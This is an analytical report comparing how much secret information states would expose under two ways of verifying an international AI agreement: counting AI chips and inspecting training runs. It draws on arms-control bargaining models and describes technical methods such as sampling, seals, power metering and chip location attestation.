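# The secrecy costs to states of counting AI chips and of inspecting training runs

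## What each check must establish, and what states want to hide

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit the computing power that states and their companies use to build AI systems. Several research groups have drafted such agreements, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of the proposals. Two kinds of limit matter here, one on how many AI chips a state may hold, either in total or outside supervised buildings, and one on how large a single training run may be. States that distrust one another will want proof of compliance. Inspectors can check a limit on chips by counting hardware, but to check a limit on training runs they have to learn what the hardware did. In both cases they also learn things about the host state that are unrelated to whether it complied.

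Drafters pick computing power because it is easier to monitor than the other ingredients of AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that the most capable models need a great deal of it, that it depends on physical chips housed in buildings, and that inspectors can measure it, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms. The chip supply is also concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips.

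This comparison of counting chips and inspecting training runs covers only how much secrecy states would give up under each check, not whether a cap on chips or a cap on runs would do more to reduce the dangers of AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, makes a similar distinction. An inspector may prove that a model took fewer operations to train than a set limit, but that limit may still be the wrong one for reducing the dangers.

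### Chips, data centres and training runs

An AI chip is a high-end processor built for, or mainly used in, training and running large AI models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give Nvidia's H100 and Google's TPU as examples. They distinguish AI chips from other chips using the criteria in United States export controls, which are total performance, performance density and whether the maker markets the chip for data centres. Any treaty would need criteria of this kind to define which chips inspectors have to count.

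The world has perhaps tens of thousands of data centres, which are buildings or parts of buildings that mainly house computers. Only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors track the chips rather than the buildings. The case for tracking chips is stronger because engineers are getting better at making chips in separate places work on one job.

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its output. A training run is the computation that sets or further adjusts the weights by passing large amounts of data through the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the European Commission's research centre, puts the usual length of a frontier training run at two to four months. Afterwards, the same chips can answer users' questions with the finished model,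 simulate an aircraft wing or sort intercepted messages. Any such job, including training, is called a workload.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a group of chips. A limit on chips in effect limits this speed, while a limit on a run limits its total FLOP. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,384 H100s.

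### The inspector's questions

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of limit in one draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, so their limits are strict. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity, together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A state could still hold a great many chips in monitored facilities.

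Compute thresholds already appear in law. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. A company is allowed to cross it, but must notify the Commission and assess its model's risks.

To check a limit on chips, an inspector must establish whether the declared chips are present, in the number and of the type the state gave, and whether the state has others it didn't declare. A visit can confirm the declared chips, but finding undeclared ones requires searching everywhere else, however much access the state gives to its declared sites.

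A run inspection, the check on the size of training runs, asks more. Baker and colleagues break the task down roughly as follows:

- Did the declared workloads take place as the state described them, and do they respect the limit?
- Did the declared chips do anything else that the state did not mention?
- Does the state have undeclared groups of chips on which a prohibited run could take place?

Searching for undeclared chips poses the same problem as counting chips. Scher and Thiergart's procedure for ruling out a large run begins by locating the chips. Inspectors then set aside the facilities that could not support such a run and account for the chip-hours at the rest, until too few remain unexplained for a violation. A state that agrees to prove that no oversized run took place anywhere on its territory therefore also accepts most of the exposure of a chip count. As Baker and colleagues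 point out, a state that only wants to prove something about one declared run can reveal less, because nobody needs to account for its other chips.

### What 10,000 chips could have done

Erben and colleagues calculate the computation used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Utilisation falls well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for other calculations to finish.

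Suppose that inspectors count 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and assume that they ran at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

These values are typical. An H100 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, and training usually achieves 20% to 60% utilisation. The cluster is fairly small compared with the 100,000 H100s that xAI had at one site in Memphis by July 2024.

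The result is a rough upper limit on the computation the chips could have put into training in those 90 days, and it depends on the assumptions used. It falls to 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and rises to 4.7 × 10²⁵ at 60%. Using less precise 8-bit numbers roughly doubles a chip's peak speed, and doubling the time doubles the total. An inspector who wants a limit that a cheat could not exceed would have to assume the high end of each range.

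The chip count sets a ceiling on computation but doesn't show how the owner used the chips within it. The count would be the same if the owner had spent the whole quarter on one model almost as large as Llama 3.1 405B, trained thirty models that each stayed just inside MIRI's limit of 10²⁴, or served chatbot users and trained nothing.

This matters more when there are more chips. At 40% utilisation, the 10,000 chips pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three days, so counting them cannot show that their owner stayed within that limit. Sixteen H100s would need almost five years to reach it. A tight enough limit on chips therefore achieves much of what a limit on training runs would, without anyone having to check what the chips were computing. But many small groups might work together in secret, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

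A second way to calculate the size of a run starts from the model instead of the hardware. For most current models, training takes about six FLOP per active weight for each token, or piece of data, in the training set. Erben and colleagues find that the two methods agree to within a factor of two, so each is a useful check on the other. The hardware method requires the developer to disclose the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilisation. A developer may regard its utilisation as confidential, but Erben and colleagues judge it less sensitive than the model's architecture and the size of its dataset, which the second method requires.

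### The secrets and who would want them

The secrecy cost of a check is the harm that a state expects from what the check reveals beyond whether the state is complying. Some of that harm comes from what inspectors see directly, and some comes from collateral inference, which means working out a secret from data that inspectors collected only to check compliance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" and sees it as sharpest where basic facts, such as the location or capacity of computers, could reveal something of strategic value. Political scientists have studied this tradeoff in older kinds of arms control.

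Model weights are the most portable of the secrets. They are stored as a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model without paying for the training, or retrain it to remove its safeguards. Rival companies, foreign governments and criminals would all want them. The model's design, training data and training methods are less useful to criminals but valuable to competitors, who could use them to imitate the current model and build their own next one. Baker and colleagues count weights and algorithms as the core intellectual property of AI companies. They also note that datasets may hold sensitive information about individuals, who therefore have an interest in secrecy alongside companies and states. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report accepts that the content of a training run may be secret and favours checks that don't expose code, weights or data.

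National-security workloads, the computing done for a state's armed forces or intelligence services, are the state's secrets even when a company owns the chips. A foreign intelligence service would want to read their content, and would also gain from learning which buildings run them and in which weeks those buildings are busiest.

Military planners in a rival state would also want to know the size and location of a country's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues concede that an adversary could use declarations of who owns which chips to choose targets, but they rate these declarations as less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used. They add that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, despite a similar risk. But those two states could deter each other, and a state with few data centres and weak defences may find the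 precedent less reassuring.

A government that is short of chips has reason to hide this from rivals, who would exploit it. It has perhaps more reason to hide it from a government whose export controls caused the shortage, because a count would show that government how well the controls work and where smugglers get round them. This argument rests on incentives, and Koopmanschap and Barten's figures do not show any state concealing a shortage. They do show how much outsiders can see. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. It has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. A wider search would raise that share, because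 Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies presumably know more than the public does. Still, the locations of chips seem to be much better hidden than their ownership.

Weights, designs, data and methods are mostly commercial secrets held by firms, while security workloads, the full extent of national capacity and supply shortages are state secrets. A government that signs a treaty may therefore be putting firms' secrets at risk rather than its own. It can order a company to admit inspectors and compensate it for a stolen design, but it has no similar remedy if its own intelligence work is exposed. According to Baker and colleagues, states in past arms control cared most about leaks that would create serious security risks, and to a lesser extent about trade secrets.

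That ranking may not fully apply to AI. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that major powers increasingly treat the most capable models as a national security priority, and Scher and Thiergart expect states to take part in major future projects. A government that sees models this way will guard a private company's weights much as it guards its own files, and would resist a foreign inspector on the company's behalf.

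In arms control, states have limited such exposure through managed access, which is inspection under agreed restrictions that let the host protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* lets a host cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it covered is unrelated to the suspected violation.

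National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which it uses without entering the other state's sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

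## Political theory of inspection and secrecy

Satellites and spies leave gaps in what a state knows about its rival's arms, and the rival has to let in inspectors to fill them. Arming is expensive, so both states would be better off with an arms control deal they could trust. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that such deals are rare because the access needed to verify them also exposes weaknesses, which the other side could exploit in a war or an arms race. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, is incomplete in their view because a state can remove that fear by giving the other side enough access.

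### Deals without inspectors

Their model has two players, an inspecting state and a host. In every period, the two divide a set of disputed issues worth 1 in total. Both value a benefit one period from now at δ times the same benefit today, where δ is less than 1. The host may try to arm, which in an AI agreement would mean acquiring chips beyond the limit or carrying out an oversized training run.

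At the start of each period, the inspecting state either starts a conflict, which ends the game, or offers the host a share of the disputed issues. The host chooses whether to be open or closed to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. A host that accepts can still invest in arming, at a cost k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone sees a success immediately. If the attempt fails, the inspecting state detects it with probability τo when the host is open and τc when the host is closed, where τo ≥ τc.

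Conflict here covers invasion, limited strikes, sanctions and a matching arms build-up. The host does best in a conflict if it has newly armed. If it hasn't, openness to inspection can weaken its prospects but not improve them, and can help the inspecting state but not hurt it, because inspectors may recruit informants or record targets.

Without a deal, the host arms and stays closed, and the inspecting state either tolerates this or fights. Coe and Vaynman add in their online appendix that the host then keeps secrets to protect its position in a possible conflict, not to hide its arming, which its rival already assumes. Refusing inspectors is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it looks.

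In a closed deal, the host promises not to arm, the inspecting state offers it a larger share in return, and nobody visits anybody. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for such a deal to hold:

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the surplus, the amount the two sides together gain from the deal compared with its collapse. G is how much better off the host would be newly armed than punished. The left side is the surplus the host puts at risk, multiplied by the probability that an attempt to cheat comes to light, either because it worked or because it failed and the rival noticed. The right side is the temptation to cheat, the expected gain from one attempt minus its cost.

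As an invented example, let δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2, S = 2 and G = 8. The temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 8 − 0.2 = 0.52. The left side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τc) × 2, or 0.18 + 1.62τc, which reaches 0.52 when τc is about 0.21. The inspecting state therefore has to notice roughly one failed attempt in five. At that rate, in about two cases out of three, it would catch a host that kept trying before the host succeeded.

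The required detection rate rises when cheating brings its benefits sooner. If λ doubles to 0.2, the rate goes from 0.21 to 0.61. This matters for training runs because a large cluster can pass a strict limit within days. A larger surplus lowers the required rate, so if conflict would harm the inspecting state more and S = 3, a rate of about 0.10 is enough. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to a race for superintelligence, concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that a deal on superintelligence could survive a less than ideal trade-off. The inequality suggests one way this could be right, provided both governments really expect the race to be ruinous.

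### When access helps the inspecting state

If a state's own intelligence falls short, the host has to open up, and the deal must then meet two requirements. Coe and Vaynman's transparency requirement is the minimum detection rate that deters cheating. The condition is the same as for a closed deal, with τo in place of τc, except that the inspecting state may now punish a cheat whose secrets it has already seen. Their security requirement is an upper limit on openness, beyond which the inspecting state would rather use what it has learnt than keep the bargain:

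1 + δW − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W is the value of conflict to the inspecting state once the host has opened up. N is the value of conflict to a newly armed host, and V is the host's expected payoff if the deal collapses before its arming succeeds. The left side adds what the inspecting state could gain by attacking to what the host could gain by shutting the inspectors out and arming openly. The right side is the total value the two states can share over all periods. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by walking away, so if the left side is larger, no division of the total can satisfy both.

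In the numerical example, the total is 10. Suppose conflict with a closed, unarmed host is worth 7 to the inspecting state and 1 to the host, and a newly armed host would get 9. These values give the S of 2 and the G of 8 used above. The security requirement then becomes 0.9W + 2.42 ≤ 10, so W can be at most about 8.42.

If inspections leak something that raises the inspecting state's W from 7 to 8 and leaves the host's own prospects at 1, the surplus halves and the required detection rate rises from 0.21 to 0.53. When W is 8.4, the required rate is 0.96. Once W exceeds 8.42, an improvement of about a fifth, even certain detection can't sustain the deal.

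Detection and W usually rise together, because access increases both. Suppose the inspecting state's own intelligence gives a detection rate of only 0.1. If every further 0.1 of detection adds 0.1 to W, a deal is possible from a detection rate of about 0.23 upwards. If every further 0.1 adds 0.5 to W, no level of inspection makes a deal possible. If access revealed nothing useful beyond compliance, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat, because the host could keep granting more access until its rival was satisfied.

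The security requirement includes the inspecting state's gain from a leak but not the host's loss. A leak that cost a company money without strengthening the rival state would not undermine the deal. The model therefore fits theft of AI model weights by a rival government better than theft by criminals, although a host would want to avoid both.

How steeply W rises depends on what the treaty limits and on the host country. Coe and Vaynman expect a severe trade-off where the limited item is small, quick to produce at many sites or similar to permitted items, because inspectors must then look harder. They also expect one where other secrets are "colocated" with the item. A country with a free press, in which civilian firms own the relevant sites, has less to fear from inspection than one whose army owns them. Inspecting a commercial data centre would therefore be less risky, unless an intelligence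 agency rented part of it.

In the basic model only one state is inspected, whereas the United States and China would presumably inspect each other. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can each arm and inspect the other. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, they cannot agree to mutual inspections. An international inspectorate that reported only on compliance would avoid the trade-off in principle, but each side would have to believe that it would report the other's violations and that the other's spies had not infiltrated it.

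### Leaks that a better instrument can stop

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) separates two sources of harm that the model combines in W. Sometimes the information that proves compliance is itself dangerous. A state that lists its military bases for inspection also gives others a list of targets, and better inspection equipment can't change that. In other cases, the harm comes from information that inspectors pick up beyond what they need to verify compliance, and better equipment or stricter rules can reduce it.

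This distinction separates the two checks on AI fairly well. A chip count has to establish the number, type and location of the chips, so part of its secrecy cost is unavoidable. Inspectors may also learn things they do not need to know. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of inspectors who come to certify the amount of computing power in a data centre and learn what security systems it has. A run inspection has to establish only whether the total number of FLOP stayed below a limit, so inspectors do not need to learn the code, data, weights or purpose of the work. A run inspection can therefore expose much more than a chip count, but engineers also have much more scope to reduce what it exposes.

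A state loses no secrecy by revealing what its rival already knows. Vaynman makes this point about commercial satellites, which have made the locations of many bases widely known. It should also apply to the largest data centres, but it doesn't apply to well-hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that if a state actively conceals its facilities, outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. States therefore cannot reach a closed deal that sets a tight limit on chips.

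To reduce how much an inspection reveals beyond what it needs to, the two sides need what Vaynman calls demonstrable control, meaning that the host can limit what an instrument collects and can see that the limit holds. A human inspector doesn't allow this, because the host can choose the route and confiscate the notes but can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering. By contrast, the host can fix a mounted camera's resolution and line of sight. Old, well-understood instruments have an advantage because the inspecting state reveals little by explaining how they work. Vaynman rated AI poorly as a monitoring tool for this reason, expecting that states would keep their algorithms secret and that no host could be sure what those algorithms might extract.

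### Where chips and training runs belong

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two dimensions to identify which technologies produce a severe trade-off. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, judging by its physical properties, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. It determines how closely inspectors have to look. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheap it is. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors will see besides what they came to check.

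They classified 24 weapons technologies from the modern era. Some changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes in four zones.

| Zone | Episodes | Examples | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, niche | 2 | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Limits with few information problems |
| Indistinguishable, niche | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Some narrow limits, at times with intrusive inspections |
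| Distinguishable, integrated | 16 | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles | Many limits, checked by national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable, integrated | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology | Almost nothing |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last of these zones the dead zone. The one agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. The pattern fits their argument but is modest evidence, because only two episodes fall in the most favourable zone, they coded the episodes themselves, and they count several as neutral because other causes may explain the outcome.

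"Dual Use Deception", by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, places AI in the "dead zone", its term for technologies where arms control is least likely to succeed. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, with any difference hidden in the source code. They also expect states to refuse access to that code, because similar algorithms will run throughout their armed forces and industries. They suggest that governments regulate what states do with such technologies rather than what they possess.

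A limit on AI chips does not necessarily belong among the indistinguishable and highly integrated technologies. Vaynman and Volpe's data set contains no chips, because they left out components of larger systems, such as microprocessors. They do say that most of the technologies they left out would fall into this category. But their test is whether an inspector can tell military from civilian use, and if a limit covered every AI chip, inspectors wouldn't need to make that distinction. Coe and Vaynman consider a similar idea in a footnote on the years between the world wars. If states had banned all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, inspectors wouldn't have needed to tell an army lorry from a farmer's. The objection was the damage to the civilian economy, and a strict cap on AI chips faces the same objection.

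With such a cap, the inspector only has to recognise an AI chip, which technical specifications make fairly easy. Chips would then be like warships and armoured vehicles, which are easy to identify but used everywhere. They are closer to armoured vehicles, because spies could watch a battleship under construction for years, whereas states needed inspectors to verify numbers of smaller and more mobile weapons, and restricted where those inspectors could go. The comparison no longer holds if a treaty exempts military chips, because inspectors would again have to find out who was using which chips for what.

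A training run is harder to place in a favourable category. The same chips also do other commercial and military work, so an outsider has little evidence of what they are being used for, and an inspector may learn a good deal about that other work. Both problems suggest that training runs fall in the dead zone.

Two things could lower the secrecy cost of inspecting training runs. The inspector needs to know a run's size but not its purpose, which may require less access to an AI system's inner workings than Vaynman and Volpe have in mind. A state could also keep its large training runs on separate chips from its national-security workloads. Inspecting runs would then be more like inspecting nuclear plants, which states accepted partly because the plants were separate from the rest of their military power. States can therefore choose, to some extent, how closely to integrate the two kinds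 of computing, although separate clusters cost money and the inspecting state would still want to know what the other chips were doing.

### Separating the signal from the secret

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, applies this literature to a specific bargain between the United States and China. Each would declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP on covered chips, and would carry out such runs only under monitoring. There would be no cap. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request managed access if the evidence pointed to a breach. Each side would get warning of the other's progress. Daley concedes that a state that expected its lead to become permanent and decisive would have no reason to take part.

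A monitor might ask for chip inventories, how the chips are connected, utilisation, network traffic and workload details. The same information could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national-security work. Daley proposes a design requirement he calls filterability. The monitoring system must keep evidence of compliance technically and institutionally separate from the host's secrets, and the host must be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. An inspector's promise to ignore the secrets is not enough. Filterability extends Vaynman's concept of demonstrable control from a single instrument to a whole inspection regime.

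Even when each report is filtered, many reports together can reveal sensitive information. An attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by a chip or device about its identity, location or activity. A single attestation that a cluster stayed within the limit may reveal almost nothing else to a rival. Daley warns that a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. Analysts could combine such data with power consumption, satellite images, job advertisements and publications. They could also store the data and reanalyse it later with better AI systems, so a host has to consider what its rival may be able to work out years from now. Counting chips and inspecting training runs both carry this risk, but an occasional chip count produces far less data than continuous monitoring of workloads.

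Daley mainly argues that these problems make one another worse. A host that fears collateral inference will supply less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, so the other side asks for more access, and the host becomes more afraid. Domestic opponents of a deal can exploit the doubt, since no instrument can determine how much risk of cheating is acceptable. In the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, and Daley regards both numbers as political judgements. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the detection rate and W, so progress in monitoring can make agreement harder.

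### The size of the leak

Theory of this kind cannot show how large the leak would be in a given case. Coe and Vaynman assume that access never reduces W and may increase it, but they do not specify by how much. In the numerical example, a leak that raises W from 7 to 7.5 still allows a deal at a detection rate of about 0.32, while a leak that raises it to 8.5 rules out any deal. Judging whether a chip count or a run inspection is tolerable requires knowing which of these leaks it resembles.

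Their historical evidence doesn't provide the number either. It covers three settings chosen for their variety, and mainly shows how dangerous officials believed inspections were. Such beliefs can change quickly, as when Soviet leaders in the 1980s decided that their own military had exaggerated the risk. Vaynman and Volpe grade technologies only as high or low on each dimension, so two technologies in the same zone may leak very different amounts of information.

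Daley calls it conjecture that monitoring of large-scale computing could be made filterable against a hostile state. Researchers have begun to measure leakage, but the work he cites covers only six narrowly defined verification tasks. He adds that no treaty safeguard can limit what a national intelligence service infers from its other sources.

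## What a chip count reveals

How much a check reveals depends on what inspectors collect. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the methods of nuclear accounting into a detailed design for a chip count. Baker wanted to find out whether states could count AI chips reliably using mainly methods they had already accepted for nuclear arms, and tentatively concluded that they could. Baker, who later became first author of the RAND working paper, did not recommend that states adopt the design.

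Under Baker's hypothetical treaty, each state tells an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of its AI chips. It also declares the machines that make the chips. Data-centre-quality chips are allowed only in factories, data centres, storage and scrapping facilities, or briefly in transit between them. Such a chip anywhere else is a violation, whatever it was computing. Inspectors can compare the number of chips that left the factories with the number at declared sites.

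### Factory and sales records

Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart, so the count can start there. Baker would install instruments on the production machines, check what materials each factory buys and station monitors at its gates. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest the cruder method of estimating the most chips a factory can make from its floor area or from the number of lithography machines it uses to print circuits onto silicon.

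Instruments on the machines would show actual output, perhaps week by week, while floor area shows only the upper limit. Inspectors do not learn who will use the chips or for what with either method. Wasil and colleagues also propose letting inspectors examine sample chips midway through production, to confirm that the chips contain any monitoring features a treaty requires. These examinations would bring inspectors much closer to the manufacturing process, but a simple count does not require them.

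Avellar and Grunewald (2026) wrote *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* to guide the enforcement of United States export controls, but they suggest that the same methods could help monitor an international agreement. To check chips after they leave the factory, an auditor picks a random sample and follows each chip through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse logs. The auditor learns who bought how many chips, from whom and by what route. The documents also include a statement of intended use, which a count doesn't need. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as non-invasive but weak, because sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures.

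### Counting by sample

Inspectors do not have to look at every chip. They choose identifiers at random from the declared list, the operator gives them access to those chips, and they check that each one is there. Baker gives a formula for the number of chips to check in each round:

n = log(1 − p) / log(1 − M/N)

Inspectors can check a random sample of the listed chips to see whether any are missing from their declared places. If 50,000 of a million listed chips are missing, a sample of 45 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 90 has a 99% chance. If 1,000 are missing, inspectors need to check about 2,300 for a 90% chance. To have the same chance of detecting the loss of 16 chips, the number that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility, they would have to check about 144,000. Sampling therefore exposes very little to inspectors unless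 the treaty is concerned with small diversions, in which case it exposes a great deal. Inspectors also have to repeat the sampling several times a year, because a training run may last only a few months.

The operator could claim that a missing chip had just left for another site. Baker would therefore require each site to keep chips for a minimum period after they arrive.

During a visit, inspectors see the building, its security, the racks and the generation of the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company send a floor plan or rack map in advance and let auditors photograph the equipment and take screenshots of inventory records. They rate on-site inspection as invasive. The inspectors don't see the programs or the contents of the chips' memory, but they may see cabling that shows how many chips can work together. In a remote video inspection, company staff would also show system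 dashboards, which might indicate how busy the chips are. A host could reasonably insist on hiding the cabling and the dashboards.

Looking for extra chips at a declared site requires more access than confirming that the listed ones are there. Baker's inspectors would enter rooms that supposedly contain no chips, compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, and watch the exits so that nobody could move chips during the visit. If the operator shares the building with other tenants, the inspection would expose their rooms too.

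Wasil and colleagues list identifiers first among the things to inspect at a data centre, but they also list logs of chip activity and records of large training runs, which belong to an inspection of training runs. A treaty that limits only chips would have to exclude those logs and records from inspection, or the host would lose as much secrecy as if it had accepted both checks.

Serial-number labels are weak evidence, however. In 2026, United States prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China, in which inspectors saw non-working replicas with serial-number stickers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works, and note that a cryptographic reply from a powered-on chip would be stronger evidence than a serial number. Both checks would make a count more reliable but bring inspectors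 closer to running machines.

In another of their methods, the inspector never enters the building. The authority names a few chips by serial number, and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby embassy or similar office. A chip that arrives in time was probably already in the country, and the authority does not need to learn which building it came from. By Baker's formula, 45 such requests could give good evidence that a state still has most of a million declared chips. They could not show that the chips had been in a supervised building, so this method suits a limit on a state's total better than a limit on unsupervised chips.

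### Seals, cameras and power meters

Between visits, seals can show whether anyone has opened a rack or a server. They reveal almost nothing else, but they interfere with maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace one nearly every week, and somebody would have to break a seal and account for the old chip each time.

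Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors install their own cameras, pointed at the chips, to see whether anyone removes, adds or alters them. Joint monitors at the gates would watch for chips coming in or out. The cameras would also record more than inspectors need, such as which staff work on the machines and when the site expands. To limit this, the host can fix the camera's view and store the footage on site until an inspector has a reason to ask for it.

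Power accounting compares the electricity a site uses with the amount its declared chips should need. Inspectors see only the site's power use, and no code or data. Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. A site that declares 10,000 H100s should therefore use roughly 13 megawatts, and a reading of 20 megawatts would need an explanation. The comparison works poorly when a building contains both old and new chips, or both AI chips and ordinary ones.

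A site's power use depends partly on how hard its chips are working. Wasil and colleagues propose using energy readings to estimate the FLOP a site has performed, and Scher and colleagues observe that power, heat and network traffic can indicate something about a data centre's operations. A continuous power record would show in which weeks an intelligence agency's computers were busiest, so power monitoring may be the most revealing of the routine counting steps. The host could instead share only each month's highest reading, which is weaker evidence than the full record but would still help inspectors find a large number of extra chips.

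### Location attestation

A chip can also help to prove its location. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the landmark. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how measurements from several landmarks, over the internet or satellite links, narrow down the position.

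The inspecting side learns that a particular chip is switched on and roughly where it is. Scher and Thiergart consider this low precision an advantage, because a state may be able to show that a chip is within its borders without revealing the address. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as not invasive and highly effective, and estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing a version of the method.

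The method misses chips in warehouses or in transit, and chips on an isolated network may be unable to respond, which would exclude many of the computers that a state most wants to hide. Network routes can also distort the timing. Scher and Thiergart are most concerned about the secret key, because anyone who extracts it can make another chip respond in place of the real one. They doubt that existing chips are secure against a capable state with physical access.

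In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips by small manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and uses the order in which they succeed as a fingerprint. They ran it on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, ten times at each of two settings. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time.

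Twenty-four chips are too few to show that the method would work for a million, and Tee and Happel did not test whether the fingerprints survive shipping or changes in temperature. Each run also took about 2.9 seconds, and if that time varied by one part in a thousand, the uncertainty in the chip's distance would exceed 400 kilometres. To deter cheats, Tee and Happel suggest keeping further fingerprinting programs in reserve and sending them later. The host would then have to run unfamiliar code from its rival on chips that may hold secret weights, which is close to the opposite of what Vaynman calls demonstrable control.

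With that exception, a count doesn't reveal the model's secrets. Inspectors could do most of it with the chips switched off, because a chip's identifier, seal and place in a rack are the same whether it last trained a chatbot or simulated a warhead. Power meters and attestation need running chips, but they measure electricity, identity and delay. Inspectors can measure these without the weights, source code or training data, so the host never has to hand them over.

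### The secrets a count exposes

A chip count can still expose at least six kinds of information about the state itself. The table lists them from most to least harmful. The order is a judgement based on what a rival could do with each, since none of the engineering studies measures the harm.

| What a count can reveal | What a rival could do with it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Military and intelligence sites with AI chips | Find unknown sites and estimate their computing power | Keep AI chips out of sensitive bases, with special access rules for any that remain |
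| Addresses of civilian data centres | Plan attacks or sabotage | Let only the inspectorate hold addresses |
| Output of domestic chip factories | Judge how well the state could manage without imports | Annual totals, reported late |
| Smuggled chips | Trace the sellers and close the route | Hashed identifiers |
| Total national capacity | Exploit a shortage or respond to a lead | A statement that the total is below the limit |
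| Generations of chips in use | Judge the quality of the stock | One aggregate figure in H100 equivalents |

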